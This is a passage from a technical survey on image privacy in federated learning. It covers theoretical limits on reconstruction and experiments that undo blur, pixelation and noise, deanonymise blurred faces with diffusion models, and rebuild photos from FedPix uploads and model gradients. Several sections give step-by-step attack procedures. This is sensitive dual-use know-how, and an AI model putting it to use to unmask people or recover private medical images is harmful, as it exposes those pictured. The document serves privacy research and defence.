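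Photographs don't fit that assumption, because they fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values and attackers have billions of examples of them. The definition also requires someone to choose ℓ and η, and a reconstruction can do harm without having a small pixel error. Balle and colleagues give the example of one that shows a car's licence plate correctly but gets the background wrong. In the diffusion-model attacks of Schwethelm and colleagues, reconstructions at intermediate noise levels no longer matched the original photo but still shared features such as the person's gender. Their attack also did worse when the diffusion model was trained on a different kind of image, and no existing bound accounted well for this.

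A privacy guarantee can avoid assumptions about what the attacker knows by requiring protection for every pair of candidate photos, however likely the attacker considers each one. Balle and colleagues proved that any procedure meeting a strict enough version of this requirement is differentially private. Any advantage over differential privacy therefore comes entirely from assumptions about what the attacker does not know.

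*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) assumes the attacker has a shortlist of candidates that includes the true image, which favours the attacker. It derives a limit on the attacker's success against DP-SGD, and an actual attack nearly reaches that limit. Training settings with the same ε and δ can lead to quite different reconstruction rates, so the limit has to be calculated from the noise schedule itself. Assuming a shortlist is cautious for a hospital's photos, but success means picking the exact image, so a near-copy counts as a failure.

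### Limits on the average error

In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022) proved a lower bound on the mean squared error of an attacker's reconstruction. The bound uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of the shared output changes when a pixel of the original changes. If F is the Fisher information averaged over the pixels, an unbiased attack, one whose result is correct on average over the noise, has a mean squared error of at least 1/F.

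For a photo with added noise of variance 0.15, F is 1/0.15, so no unbiased attack can have an error below 0.15, which is the error of the noised copy itself. The theorem does not cover biased guesses, such as the plain grey square, which had an error of 0.0625. Nearly all practical attacks are biased, because they rely on knowledge of what photos look like.

Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, extended the limit to every attack by adding a term for the prior:

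average squared error ≥ 1 / (F + P).

Here F is also averaged over the possible photos, and P measures how sharply the prior concentrates on particular images. If every pixel value were an independent normal variable with variance 0.0625, P would be 1/0.0625 = 16. The minimum error in reconstructing the noised photo would then be 1/(6.7 + 16) ≈ 0.044, or a PSNR of at most about 13.6 decibels. In real photos, nearby pixels are usually alike, so P is larger, the minimum error is lower, and a denoiser can do much better by comparing neighbouring pixels.

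Nobody can write down P for photographs, so Maeng and colleagues estimated it with a neural network. The mathematics also requires a smooth prior, which photos lack, so they first added a little noise to the images themselves. With smoothing noise of standard deviation 0.25, the bound held against the attacks they tried on CIFAR-10. With 0.01, one attack's error fell below the bound, probably because the network underestimated what an attacker can know. The bound limits how well someone can recover the smoothed image, noise included, so with heavy smoothing an attacker who recovered the clean photo would still have a large error.

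They therefore recommend treating the number as a guideline when the estimate is inexact. The number is also an average over all photos, so an individual photo may be easier to recover.

Data perturbed this way can remain useful for training. One test used the first layers of a network trained on a different photo collection as the encoder and added noise to the output. A classifier trained on the encoded CIFAR-10 photos reached 80% accuracy at a moderate noise setting and 70% when F was ten times smaller, compared with about 93% for the same type of network without encoding. The test did not include separate reconstruction attacks.

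### Limits for alterations without noise

The bound of Maeng and colleagues falls to zero as the noise does, so it gives no useful guarantee for blurring or downsizing alone. Hwang and colleagues improved it by treating each direction in image space (a pattern of pixel changes) separately. Suppose an encoding retains two directions, with Fisher information 100 in one and 1 in the other, and ignore the prior. The older bound averages the information before inverting it, which gives a minimum error of 2/101, or about 0.02. The new bound averages the errors in the two directions, which gives ½(1/100 + 1/1), or about 0.5, because precise information about the first direction does not reduce the error in the second.

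This allows a lower limit on reconstruction error for some deterministic encoders, even though they can never be differentially private. An 8×8 thumbnail of a CIFAR-10 photo, for example, keeps 192 numbers and loses all information in 2,880 directions. The minimum error depends on how well the prior predicts the lost detail. If the photo is smooth, the detail is easy to guess and the limit is close to zero. The limit applies only to reconstruction, and the exact-match attack on deterministic alterations still works.

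For photographs, Hwang and colleagues again had to smooth the images, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. They also had to choose a cut-off for how little of a direction can survive before it counts as lost. Their cut-off gave valid limits in all their tests, but attacks beat the limits from a looser one. A cut-off of zero was also valid in all those tests, but it gave very loose limits.

They derived a version of the bound for LPIPS, a similarity score based on a neural network. It held in every test but was often too loose to be informative. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they found that any encoding useful for training also reveals roughly what the original image looks like. A useful encoding must preserve the label, and the average of all the images of a digit already looks much like any particular one. This doesn't apply to photos of cats, which vary too much for their average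 to resemble any one photo.

### Limits on the number of leaked bits

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much the shared output reduces uncertainty about the photo. PAC (probably approximately correct) privacy, a framework by Hanshen Xiao and Srinivas Devadas, uses it to limit how far an attacker's chance of success can rise above that of a blind guess. The limit applies to any chosen goal, such as recovering a face closely enough to recognise it. The user specifies the distribution from which the secret data come, runs the processing on many samples from it, and adds noise in proportion to how much the output varies.

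This avoids finding the worst-case sensitivity, which is usually impractical for a neural network, but the guarantee holds only on average over the stated distribution. If images are sampled from a hospital's archive, the guarantee implies little about the privacy of a patient whose scan is unlike the others, or about what an attacker could learn with an earlier scan of the same patient. Hwang and colleagues describe PAC privacy as more general than their own bounds, but note that no one has tested its bound against realistic attacks.

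For an image with added normal noise, a limit on the bits is easy to calculate. If each of the 3,072 values has variance 0.0625 across the photos a client might hold, and the noise variance is 0.15, the noised copy reveals at most

½ · 3,072 · log₂(1 + 0.0625/0.15) ≈ 772 bits.

Correlations between pixels make the true figure lower. By Fano's inequality, an attacker who has b bits of information and chooses among N equally likely candidates is right with probability at most (b + 1)/log₂ N. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) uses this inequality to cap a reconstruction attacker's advantage under differential privacy. Picking one photo out of eight billion takes 33 bits, so a limit of 772 bits does not rule it out. Lowering the limit to 10 bits would take noise with a standard deviation of about 3.7, nearly four times the range from black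 to white.

Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, turned leaked bits into a minimum reconstruction error for models trained with DP-SGD. Their attacker knows every other training record and the distribution the records come from, and sees every intermediate version of the model. The basic inequality for a record of m numbers is

expected squared error ≥ (m / 2πe) · 2^(2(h − I)/m),

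where I is the number of leaked bits and h, the entropy, is the uncertainty about the record before training. (They also add and then subtract a small amount of artificial noise to make h well defined.) The formula depends on the training procedure only through I, so in principle one could use it for shared photos too. For the independent normal pixels above, it gives 0.044 per value, the same as the Fisher bound.

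The difficulty is again the prior, here in h. Photos are highly structured, so their entropy is far below that of independent pixels and the plain formula becomes weak. Bourne and Allison split the image into small blocks and estimated the entropy of each from sample images, with a statistical confidence level. On CIFAR-10, CelebA (celebrity faces) and two other datasets, the method gave non-trivial minimum errors even for ε above 10. They report the error relative to the best guess made without seeing the model, which keeps a low-variety dataset from looking safe. They assume independent records, which does not hold for a dataset with several scans of one patient.

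According to Bourne and Allison, *Defending Against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) used a related information-theoretic inequality to design a defence, but did not estimate the entropy needed for an actual error limit.

In *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, many different batches of images produce exactly the same model update, so no attacker could be certain of having the right one. One such condition is that a batch contains more numbers than the update can independently reflect. But the batches may differ imperceptibly, and Zhang and colleagues state that their result does not exclude accurate approximate reconstruction.

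### Repeated releases

These limits also weaken when a client releases the same photo repeatedly with fresh noise each time. In the example with independent normal pixels, 25 copies raise the leak from 772 to about 5,400 bits and lower the minimum error from 0.044 to about 0.005 (roughly 23 decibels). Real photos would be less protected, because an attacker knows more in advance about what they look like.

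Researchers can prove a formal limit on what an attacker can learn from perturbed images, even if the perturbation adds no noise. To do so, they have to derive the limit for that specific perturbation, kind of photo and number of releases, and state what they assume the attacker doesn't know.

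## Experiments: recovering blurred, pixelated and noised images

*Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov, 2016) trained neural networks on pixelated photos of 530 celebrities and identified the right person 57% of the time. Its networks also recognised blurred faces and pixelated digits far more often than chance. *On the (In)effectiveness of Mosaicing and Blurring as Tools for Document Redaction* (Hill, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) recovered pixelated and blurred text almost perfectly in many common fonts.

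More recent attacks also try to rebuild the original picture. Mahloujifar and colleagues compared four alterations (cropping, Gaussian blur, pixelization, and pixelization with added noise, called DP-Pix) under two attacks. In the reversal attack, the attacker reconstructs the image and then applies a classifier trained on clean images. In the discrimination attack, the attacker skips reconstruction and trains a classifier on altered images with known labels, as McPherson's team had done.

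The researchers showed recovered faces only as illustrations, because measuring how often people could be identified raised ethical concerns. They took their measurements on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN) and 400 pictures of licence plates.

### Reversing a blur

Blurring averages neighbouring pixels with fixed weights, so a blurred photo gives one equation for every unknown pixel. With exact arithmetic, the equations for a Gaussian blur have a single solution, and anyone who knows the weights can compute the original photo. Mahloujifar and colleagues apply this to the distributions of two people's possible photos, which are as far apart after exact blurring as before.

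Real software rounds its results. PIL, a widely used image library, rounds after each of its six blurring passes, three along the rows and then three along the columns. Rounding erases any detail that the blur has made fainter than one brightness step, so a heavier blur loses more detail. Rounding also hinders the search for the original. To improve a guess, the attacker has to know how a small change in it would alter the blurred result, but after rounding most small changes have no effect. The team rebuilt each step of PIL's blur in software that can compute such effects, and treated each rounding step as if it passed changes through unaltered. The search then worked, usually in 5,000 steps.

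The table gives the main results in percent. The blur radius was a tenth of the image's diagonal for the light blur and a seventh for the heavy blur. An n × n pixelization reduces the whole digit to n² blocks. DP-Pix added noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 to each block.

| Alteration | MNIST: clean-image reader, before → after reversal | SVHN: clean-image reader, before → after reversal | MNIST: classifier trained on altered images | SVHN: classifier trained on altered images |
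|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light blur | 48 → 80 | 57 → 84 | 98 | 84 |
| Heavy blur | 13 → 59 | 30 → 55 | 96 | 72 |
| Pixelization 4 × 4 | 24 → 23 | 26 → 26 | 84 | 55 |
| Pixelization 2 × 2 | 15 → 15 | 20 → 20 | 51 | 24 |
| Pixelization 1 × 1 | 6 → 6 | 20 → 20 | 22 | 20 |
| DP-Pix 4 × 4 | 28 → 24 | 21 → 26 | 81 | 49 |
| DP-Pix 2 × 2 | 11 → 12 | 19 → 20 | 48 | 13 |

On unaltered images the readers scored 98.8% on MNIST and 94.5% on SVHN, so reversing a light blur restored most of what the blur had hidden. On licence plates, reversing the blur raised the share of characters read correctly from 35% to 88% for the lighter blur and from 26% to 60% for the heavier one. The plate reader scores about 22% even on a plate reduced to one colour, perhaps because it relies on the fixed layout of European plates.

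### Why pixelization resisted reversal, and what it still leaked

Reversal did not help against pixelization because the search cannot distinguish the original from any other picture with the same block averages. Even the pixelated picture is a perfect solution, since pixelating it again changes nothing. A 4 × 4 grid reduces a greyscale digit from several hundred numbers to 16. Cropping is the extreme case because a black square looks the same whatever it covers, and Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore left it out of the attack tables.

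But those 16 numbers are enough to read most handwritten digits. A classifier trained on 4 × 4 pixelated MNIST digits got 84% right, and one given only four blocks got 51%. Even a single block gave 22%, about twice what guessing would give, probably because some digits take more ink than others. In 2016, McPherson and colleagues got similar results on MNIST, 83% with 16 blocks and 52% with four.

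The same attack did worse on house numbers (SVHN), which vary more in colour, lighting and typeface, scoring 55% at 4 × 4 and 24% at 2 × 2. Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that pixelization and DP-Pix are considerably more private on realistic data, but part of the drop may come from a weak attack. About 20% of the SVHN test digits are ones, so always answering "1" would beat the classifier trained on 2 × 2 DP-Pix images, which scored 13%. A better-trained classifier should reach at least 20%, so the scores for coarse DP-Pix are weak evidence of what those images contain.

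DP-Pix adds noise that comes with a formal privacy guarantee in other settings, but here the noise was also too small to matter much. Suppose two greyscale faces differ by 0.1 in each of 16 block averages, which puts them 0.4 apart. With noise of 0.04, the best test of which face produced a given picture would be wrong about 3 times in 10 million.

The team says discrimination has a weaker goal but less realistic assumptions, because the attacker needs labelled examples altered in the same way. For images shared in federated learning, these examples are easy to get, since an attacker who knows the alteration can apply it to public photos and label them by any property of interest.

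How much pixelation hides also depends on how many people the image could show. McPherson and colleagues pixelated small greyscale portraits of 40 people to about 6 × 7 blocks. Their network identified the right person 96% of the time, as often as on the clear portraits. The test had only two photos per person, and all ten photos of each person came from one small collection, so accuracy would probably be lower on photos taken elsewhere. With 530 celebrities and a finer 14 × 14 grid, accuracy was 57%, compared with 75% on unaltered photos.

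### The cost of altering a face and of altering a whole image

Altering only the faces in photos reduces a model's accuracy very little. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained a standard classifier on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photos. Its accuracy was 75.9% with untouched photos, 75.4% when a single average colour replaced each face, 75.1% when a black square did, and 75.0% when faces were blurred. Performance fell more on tasks that depend on the body, with one measure of pose estimation dropping by up to 2.5 points. Blur was the least private of the four alterations and gained almost no accuracy, so the team recommends pixelization or DP-Pix instead.

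That result covers photos whose labels do not depend on the face. A federated client that pixelates the whole image also alters what the model has to learn. On CIFAR-10, McPherson and colleagues' network reached 90% accuracy on the original photos, 82% with blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, 70% with 4 × 4, 54% with 8 × 8 and 32% with 16 × 16. The paper presents these accuracies as attack results, but they also measure how useful the pixelated photos are for training. When the sensitive fact is the label itself, such as a diagnosis, any alteration that lowers the attack's accuracy also makes the photos less useful for training.

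### Attackers who know what faces look like

The search that failed against pixelization had no data prior with which to choose among the many originals that fit. *Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2022) tested an attack with such a prior on 15 ways of anonymising faces. The attacker altered photos of 4,500 celebrities, trained a network to restore the clear photo from each altered one, and used it on altered photos of 300 other people. An ordinary face recogniser then compared the restored photos with clear photos of the same 300 people. The attacker needed to be able to apply each alteration but not to know how it worked.

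Eleven of the 15 methods were at least partly reversible, including blur, pixelization, Gaussian noise and DP-Pix. Across all 15, the recogniser identified the right person 49% of the time on average. Four methods kept recognition accuracy below 15% for every attack based on the team's network. Two of these average each face with similar faces of other people, and two replace it with a generated face. Todt and colleagues attribute the difference to what remains in the picture. Blur and pixelization spread out identifying information, and noise leaves the overall shape of the face intact, whereas replacing the face removes the identifying information.

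These results do not contradict the Meta tests on pixelization, because the grids probably differed. One setting that Todt and colleagues describe keeps 16 × 16 blocks of a face, while the Meta team kept 4 × 4 blocks or fewer of a digit. Together, the two sets of results suggest that coarse pixelization protects much better than fine pixelization, but they include no test of coarsely pixelized faces against an attacker who knows faces.

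The trained attack worked best when its training images had been altered in exactly the same way as the target images. Against a particular blur, accuracy fell as the blur in the training images became stronger or weaker than the real one, and it fell further when the attacker trained on pixelated photos instead. The choice of training faces mattered less, since a network trained on computer-generated faces still restored real ones well for most of the 15 methods.

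### How a diffusion model cleans a noised photo

Schwethelm and colleagues used ready-made diffusion models to attack noised photos. In their scenario, a dishonest server rigs the model so that a client's gradient is a copy of its photo. The clipping and noise of DP-SGD turn this copy into a dimmed, noised photo before the server receives it. From there, the attack is the same as for a photo that a client noised and shared on purpose.

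A diffusion model works with images at many noise levels, usually numbered from 0 (clean) to 1,000 (almost pure noise). At step t the image is

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · noise,

where x₀ is the clean image, the noise has standard deviation 1, and a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. A neural network learns to predict the noise in x_t. To generate a new picture, the model starts at step 1,000 and works down. The attack starts partway.

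1. The attacker brightens the photo back to its normal range. The noise grows by the same factor, to a standard deviation s. If the attacker does not know the factor, trying several values and keeping the best-looking result is enough.
2. At step t, the noise is √(1/a_t − 1) times as strong as it would be on a full-brightness image with noise of 1. The attacker finds the first step where this exceeds s, adds a little extra noise to match it exactly, and multiplies the photo by √a_t. The photo now looks to the model like one of its own half-finished pictures.
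3. The network predicts the noise e. Subtracting it gives an estimate of the clean photo, x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · e) / √a_t.
4. The attacker mixes this estimate with the same predicted noise at the next lower level, x_{t−1} = √a_{t−1} · x̂ + √(1 − a_{t−1}) · e, and repeats steps 3 and 4 down to step 0.

For the photo with noise of variance 0.15, s is 0.39 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or 0.77 on the scale from −1 to 1 that many diffusion models use. The matching a_t is about 0.63, which falls near step 210 in a common 1,000-step schedule. The attack therefore skips almost four fifths of the generation process, including the steps that would normally determine the picture's layout.

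Image generators usually add fresh random noise after each step to vary their pictures. Step 4 adds none, so the same noised photo always gives the same result. When Schwethelm and colleagues compared the two versions on CIFAR-10, the one without added noise gave results closer to the original photos. The attack also worked almost as well with a standard estimate of the noise level, made from the noised photo, as with the true level.

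### How much noise defeats the attack

Schwethelm and colleagues ran the attack on 5,000 test images each from CIFAR-10, CelebA-HQ (celebrity faces) and ImageNet, with the last two at 256 × 256 pixels. They scored the reconstructions with mean squared error, SSIM and LPIPS. As a baseline, they also computed the average similarity between unrelated test images. A reconstruction no closer to its original than this baseline is a new picture of the same general type.

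The noise level is given as μ = C/σ, where a lower value means more noise. At μ of 5 or below, the reconstructions were no closer to the originals than unrelated images were. At around 20, they began to differ from the originals, though broad features such as object type and colours still matched. Above that, the match was closer.

In these thresholds, C is the length to which DP-SGD shrinks the gradient, and σ is a multiplier, so the added noise has standard deviation Cσ. C/σ is therefore a signal-to-noise ratio only if C is 1, the usual choice. In that case, the noise on the photo at its original brightness has a standard deviation equal to the photo's length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) divided by μ. One CIFAR-10 photo in the paper has a length of 27.24, so μ = 30 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.91 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale.

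By the same conversion, a μ of 20 is noise of about 1.4 for this photo, and a μ of 5 is noise of about 5.4, more than five times the range from black to white. The photo with noise of variance 0.15 has a μ of about 70, far inside the range where the attack works. A 256 × 256 photo has 64 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 photo, so at similar brightness it is eight times as long and needs eight times as much noise per pixel to reach the same μ. A noise setting that protects thumbnails may therefore fail on full-size images. (The μ that Dong and colleagues use in Gaussian differential privacy would be about twice as large for the same noised CIFAR-10 photo if it had to cover any two images, since the greatest possible distance between two such images is 55.)

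The threshold marks where this diffusion attack stops returning the original picture, but other attacks remain possible. At μ = 5, an attacker who knows two candidate photos can still pick the right one about 90% of the time, if the photos differ by 0.25 per value as in the earlier example. In differential-privacy terms, μ = 5 for a single release gives an ε of about 33 at δ = 10⁻⁵, well above the values that experts regard as protective.

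### Telling recovered detail from invented detail

An attacker without the original cannot check directly which details of a sharp reconstruction are real. Schwethelm and colleagues suggest running the attack several times with the random version of the process and keeping the details that recur. They generated five pictures from each noised photo and found that the similarity among the five closely tracked their similarity to the original. In one CelebA-HQ example, hair colour stayed the same across the five down to a μ of about 20, and gender could be inferred down to about 5.

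Agreement is weaker evidence for a single detail than for a whole set of photos. If nearly everyone in the training data smiles, the five pictures will probably all smile, whatever the person in the photo was doing. Two models can agree for the same reason. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (Pavlova and Wei, 2025) reproduced an earlier finding that two models trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces turn the same random noise into similar pictures. There was no original photo to recover, so the resemblance came entirely from what both models had learned about faces.

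When Pavlova and Wei trained a model on only 100 faces, it restored lightly noised copies of those faces almost perfectly but moved unseen faces further from their originals. A model trained on ten faces apparently turned an unseen face into one of the ten, so an attacker with such a model could get a sharp picture of the wrong person.

### The attacker's data prior

Schwethelm and colleagues tested how much the attack weakens when the target images differ from those the model was trained on. They used a model trained on CIFAR-10 to attack photos from CIFAR-100, a very similar dataset with more classes, and a model trained on ImageNet's general photos to attack celebrity faces and greyscale chest X-rays. The greater the mismatch, the less noise it took to make the reconstructions no better than unrelated images. At low noise, even the badly matched models gave reasonable results, because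 the noised images still contained most of the information.

Older denoising programs use only general rules, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Two of them, one based on wavelets and one called BM3D, did much worse than the diffusion model on CIFAR-10 at every noise level tested. Withstanding these programs is therefore a much easier test for a privacy scheme than withstanding a diffusion model.

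The prior helps most when the noise is heavy. In Pavlova and Wei's tests on 80 × 80 greyscale faces, a diffusion model trained on 100,000 faces removed much of the heavy noise. At a standard deviation of 0.05 it barely helped, and below that it moved the images further from the originals. Light noise still doesn't protect a client's images, because an image with noise of 0.05 is already clear enough to recognise.

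A mismatch between the attacker's training data and the private images is unreliable protection for medical images. The chest X-rays in the test came from CheXpert, a large research collection, and an attacker could train a model on such a collection instead of on ImageNet. Another hospital in the same federation could train one on its own scans.

### The same blur against a stronger attack

Todt and colleagues tested Gaussian blur only with a 29-pixel window, and their attack looks weak against heavier blur. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained it on faces blurred with an 81-pixel window in *Restoring Gaussian Blurred Face Images for Deanonymization Attacks*, but the restored faces were still poor. In standard software, that window gives the blur a standard deviation of 12.5 pixels, at which most people could not recognise the face.

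Zhai and colleagues' attack, Revelio, restores blurred faces with a diffusion model that uses the blurred image as a guide at every step. The attacker first collects a reference database (28,000 face images in the tests) and trains the model on blurred and clear versions of them. The model makes a first restoration, and a face-matching program searches the database for the same person. If it finds a match, the attacker trains the model a little more on that person's photos in the database and restores the face again. None of the test photos were in the database, but when it contained other photos of the same person, Revelio identified them in 95.9% of cases under the heavy blur. It also estimated the width of an unknown blur window with an average error below one pixel.

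The 95.9% therefore applies to people the attacker already has pictures of. For anyone else, Revelio could still restore a face at slightly lower quality by drawing on people who look similar. It could not name the person, but someone who knows them might. The researchers tried some defences, such as compressing the blurred image, but an attacker who adapts to the defence regains most of the lost performance.

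A developer who tested the 81-pixel blur only with the earlier attack would have found little leakage. The success rates in these experiments, like the similarity scores discussed above, are only lower bounds on what the altered images leak.

New defences still base their claims on such tests. Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues (2026), in *HYDRO*, report that attackers can train networks to reverse several methods that generate a new face from the old one. Their own method generates a substitute face, adds a little noise to destroy any remaining traces of the original, and cleans the result with a diffusion model. It reduced the success of the reconstruction attacks they tried by 85.7% on average compared with the closest competitor. They argue that an attacker cannot recover the substitute face exactly without knowing the random noise the method added. But that is true of any noised photo, including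 those that Schwethelm and colleagues restored without knowing the noise, and an attacker needs only a good enough likeness to identify someone.

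## Experiments: rebuilding images from what clients send

The attacks in the experiments so far used only the altered pictures. A federated learning server also receives the labels, knows the model and can collect new material from the same clients each round. *FedPix*, which Zhao and colleagues published in October 2026, compares several kinds of sharing under these conditions, and some of the results were unfavorable to the team's own design.

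### How FedPix works

FedPix clients don't train a model. Each client passes every photo once through a small neural network, the encoder, and uploads the resulting smaller colour image with its label. By default, a CIFAR-10 photo becomes an 8×8 image, or 192 numbers. Users can look at the small image before it leaves the device, whereas looking at a model update would tell them nothing.

In each round, the server does three things.

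1. It enlarges the uploaded images to 32×32 and trains a classifier on them.
2. It improves the encoder. The server has no original photos, so it uses the enlarged uploads instead, encodes them a second time and enlarges the result.
3. It sends the improved encoder to the clients, which encode their photos again.

In the second step, the server adjusts the encoder to reduce

λ · CE + SSIM + β · PSNR,

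where CE is the classifier's error on the twice-encoded images, and the two similarity scores compare each twice-encoded image with the once-encoded one. Reducing CE keeps the information the classifier needs. Reducing SSIM and PSNR makes the encoder's output look less like its input, which the team expected to make the original photos harder to rebuild.

### The inversion attack and the comparison

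The attacker is the server, which knows the encoder V. Given an uploaded image s, it searches for the photo

x̂ = argmin over x of L(V(x), s) + γ · R(x),

where L measures the mismatch between the encoded guess and the upload. R is the data prior, here a simple penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, because most of a photo is smooth. The search adjusts the guess 500 times.

Ten clients took part in every round, each with a different mix of classes. The datasets were CIFAR-10, BloodMNIST (microscope images of blood cells), FashionMNIST (clothing) and MNIST. The team also ran a membership inference attack, but reconstruction was the main test.

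The experiments compared FedPix with FedAvg and three schemes in which clients share something other than model updates. In split learning, clients run the first layers of a network and send the resulting features. In FedDM, they share distilled images. In FedSD2C, they send compact codes for a distilled set, and only once. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. Its last row comes from a separate test that replaced the FedPix encoder with ordinary downsampling.

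| Scheme | Model accuracy | Shared image against original | Recovered image against original | Client computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 66.0% | – | – | 1,223 s |
| Split learning | 42.1% | – | 38.8 dB, SSIM 1.00 | 412 s |
| FedDM | 45.1% | 30.1 dB, SSIM 0.96 | – | 2,479 s |
| FedSD2C | 44.2% | 12.3 dB, SSIM 0.30 | 8.8 dB, SSIM 0.12 | 493 s |
| FedPix | 65.6% | 8.5 dB, SSIM 0.24 | 10.9 dB, SSIM 0.33 | 49 s |
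| Plain downsampling | 68.7% | 23.5 dB, SSIM 0.83 | – | – |

Photos rebuilt from split learning's features were almost intact. At 39 decibels, their typical error was about 1% of the range from black to white. FedDM's distilled images were near-copies of real photos at 30 decibels, even without an attack to rebuild them, although FedDM's designers call them synthetic.

FedPix protected images far better than split learning, FedDM and plain downsampling, and nearly matched FedAvg's accuracy. However, the images recovered from FedSD2C were even less like the originals, at 8.8 decibels against 10.9 for FedPix, and the same was true on FashionMNIST and MNIST. FedPix's main advantage over FedSD2C is therefore its accuracy, which was 21 points higher on CIFAR-10.

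### Why a low score says little about FedPix

A plain grey square scores about 12 decibels against a typical CIFAR-10 photo. The attack on FedPix scored 10.9, slightly worse than guessing grey without using the upload. The upload may be safe, but a poor attack or an unsuitable score could explain the result equally well.

An image can have a low PSNR relative to a photo and still reveal what the photo shows. If a photo's values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, its negative differs from it by a mean squared error of 0.25, which gives a PSNR of 6 decibels. That is lower than the PSNR of FedPix's shared images, yet anyone can turn the negative back into the photo. Training an encoder to lower PSNR and SSIM can therefore lead it to change how a photo looks while keeping its information.

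Zhao and colleagues tested this with a second attack, a restoration network trained on the attacker's own encoded images. It outperformed the search on all three similarity scores and all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, PSNR rose only from 10.9 to 11.3 decibels, but SSIM rose from 0.33 to 0.44 and LPIPS fell from 0.30 to 0.19. On FashionMNIST, PSNR rose from 8.2 to 13.8 decibels and SSIM from 0.26 to 0.56. They concluded that comparing shared images directly with the originals can understate what an attacker can recover.

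The second attack was not especially strong either. Its network was trained for only 20 passes over the data to minimise average pixel error, which favours blurry blends when many originals fit the same upload. No one has yet tried a diffusion model on FedPix, and the team says such an attack could reduce the measured protection.

Both attacks use a single upload per photo, but clients send a new version in every round, and the team sets no bound on what accumulates across rounds. The server could search for the one photo that fits all the uploads by minimising Σ L(V_t(x), s_t), where V_t is the encoder that produced upload s_t. Six rounds of 8×8 uploads contain 1,152 numbers about each photo instead of 192, although many of them will carry overlapping information.

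The size of the upload also matters within a single round. CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 37% to 65% when the team increased the upload from 4×4 to 24×24 pixels. They judged 24×24 the best compromise, but an image of that size contains 1,728 numbers, more than half as many as the original.

### Which part of FedPix makes the difference

The team also trained versions of FedPix without the SSIM and PSNR terms. If those terms protect the photos, removing them should make the recovered images more like the originals. Instead, the SSIM of recovered images fell from 0.42 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.38 to 0.28 on BloodMNIST. It rose from 0.09 to 0.17 on MNIST, as expected, and barely changed on FashionMNIST. Without the two terms, results on CIFAR-10 varied by about 0.2 between runs, so the difference there could be chance. Zhao and colleagues report that the best version changed with the dataset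 and the score, without a clear pattern.

The photos' low similarity must therefore come largely from something else. Even without the two terms, the shared CIFAR-10 images scored 8.2 decibels, compared with 23.5 for downsampling, probably because a network trained only to help a classifier doesn't have to preserve the photo's colours or brightness. The terms may also fail because they compare encodings only with each other and not with the original photos, which the server doesn't have. The team's mathematical analysis does not show that making encodings less similar to each other makes them less similar to the photos.

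### How a model update reveals an image

FedAvg has no similarity scores in the table because its clients send model updates instead of images. Zhao and colleagues note that the missing scores do not mean FedAvg is immune to reconstruction, and in the simplest case an update contains an exact copy of the photo.

Consider a network whose first layer connects every unit to every pixel. A unit with weights w and offset b turns a photo x into the number z = w·x + b. By the chain rule, the gradients of the error ℓ are

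∂ℓ/∂w = (∂ℓ/∂z) · x and ∂ℓ/∂b = ∂ℓ/∂z.

Dividing the first by the second gives x, pixel by pixel. With a batch of photos, each gradient is an average over the batch, so the division gives a weighted mixture of the photos. Most image networks instead begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights at every position. A single division does not recover the photo from these layers.

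For those networks, the attacker has to search for the image. *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic method, which Zhu, Liu and Han introduced in 2019 as Deep Leakage from Gradients.

1. The server starts with random pixels x′ as a stand-in for the client's photo.
2. It runs x′ through the shared model and computes the update Δ′ that x′ would have produced.
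3. It measures the mismatch with the client's real update Δ, as ‖Δ′ − Δ‖².
4. It adjusts x′ slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeats steps 2 to 4 thousands of times.

The attacker also needs the label, but can usually work it out from the update unless the batch contains several photos of one class.

Later attacks kept this method and improved the measure of mismatch or the data prior. In 2020 Geiping and colleagues compared only the directions of the two updates, and added the penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels that the FedPix attack also uses:

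1 − ⟨Δ′, Δ⟩ / (‖Δ′‖ ‖Δ‖) + γ · R(x′).

This worked on deeper networks and larger pictures. In 2021 Yin and colleagues also used the averages that many networks store in their normalisation layers, and Jeon and colleagues searched among the outputs of a generative model instead of among all possible pixel values.

Many federated systems compress updates to save bandwidth, for example by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest. Early experiments suggested that this also stopped reconstruction. Yue and colleagues reconstructed images from compressed updates by searching for a small version of the photo, which has fewer unknown pixels, and then restoring the detail with a trained network. They recommend that designers stop treating privacy as a by-product of compression.

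### Recovering images from noised updates

Meng and colleagues attacked noised updates with a diffusion model trained only on faces. The attack starts from random noise. After each denoising step, the attacker takes the model's current estimate of the clean picture, computes the update it would produce and compares that with the client's noised update. The next step gives 80% weight to the model's usual random move and 20% to a move that reduces the mismatch.

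Each update came from training a small convolutional network on one 256×256 celebrity photo. Without noise, the recovered photos scored 41 decibels, compared with 29 for the best earlier attack and 13 for the 2019 method.

| Variance of the noise on the update | PSNR of the recovered photo |
|---|---|
| none | 41.1 dB |
| 0.0001 | 28.0 dB |
| 0.001 | 24.1 dB |
| 0.01 | 15.0 dB |
| 0.1 | 9.0 dB |

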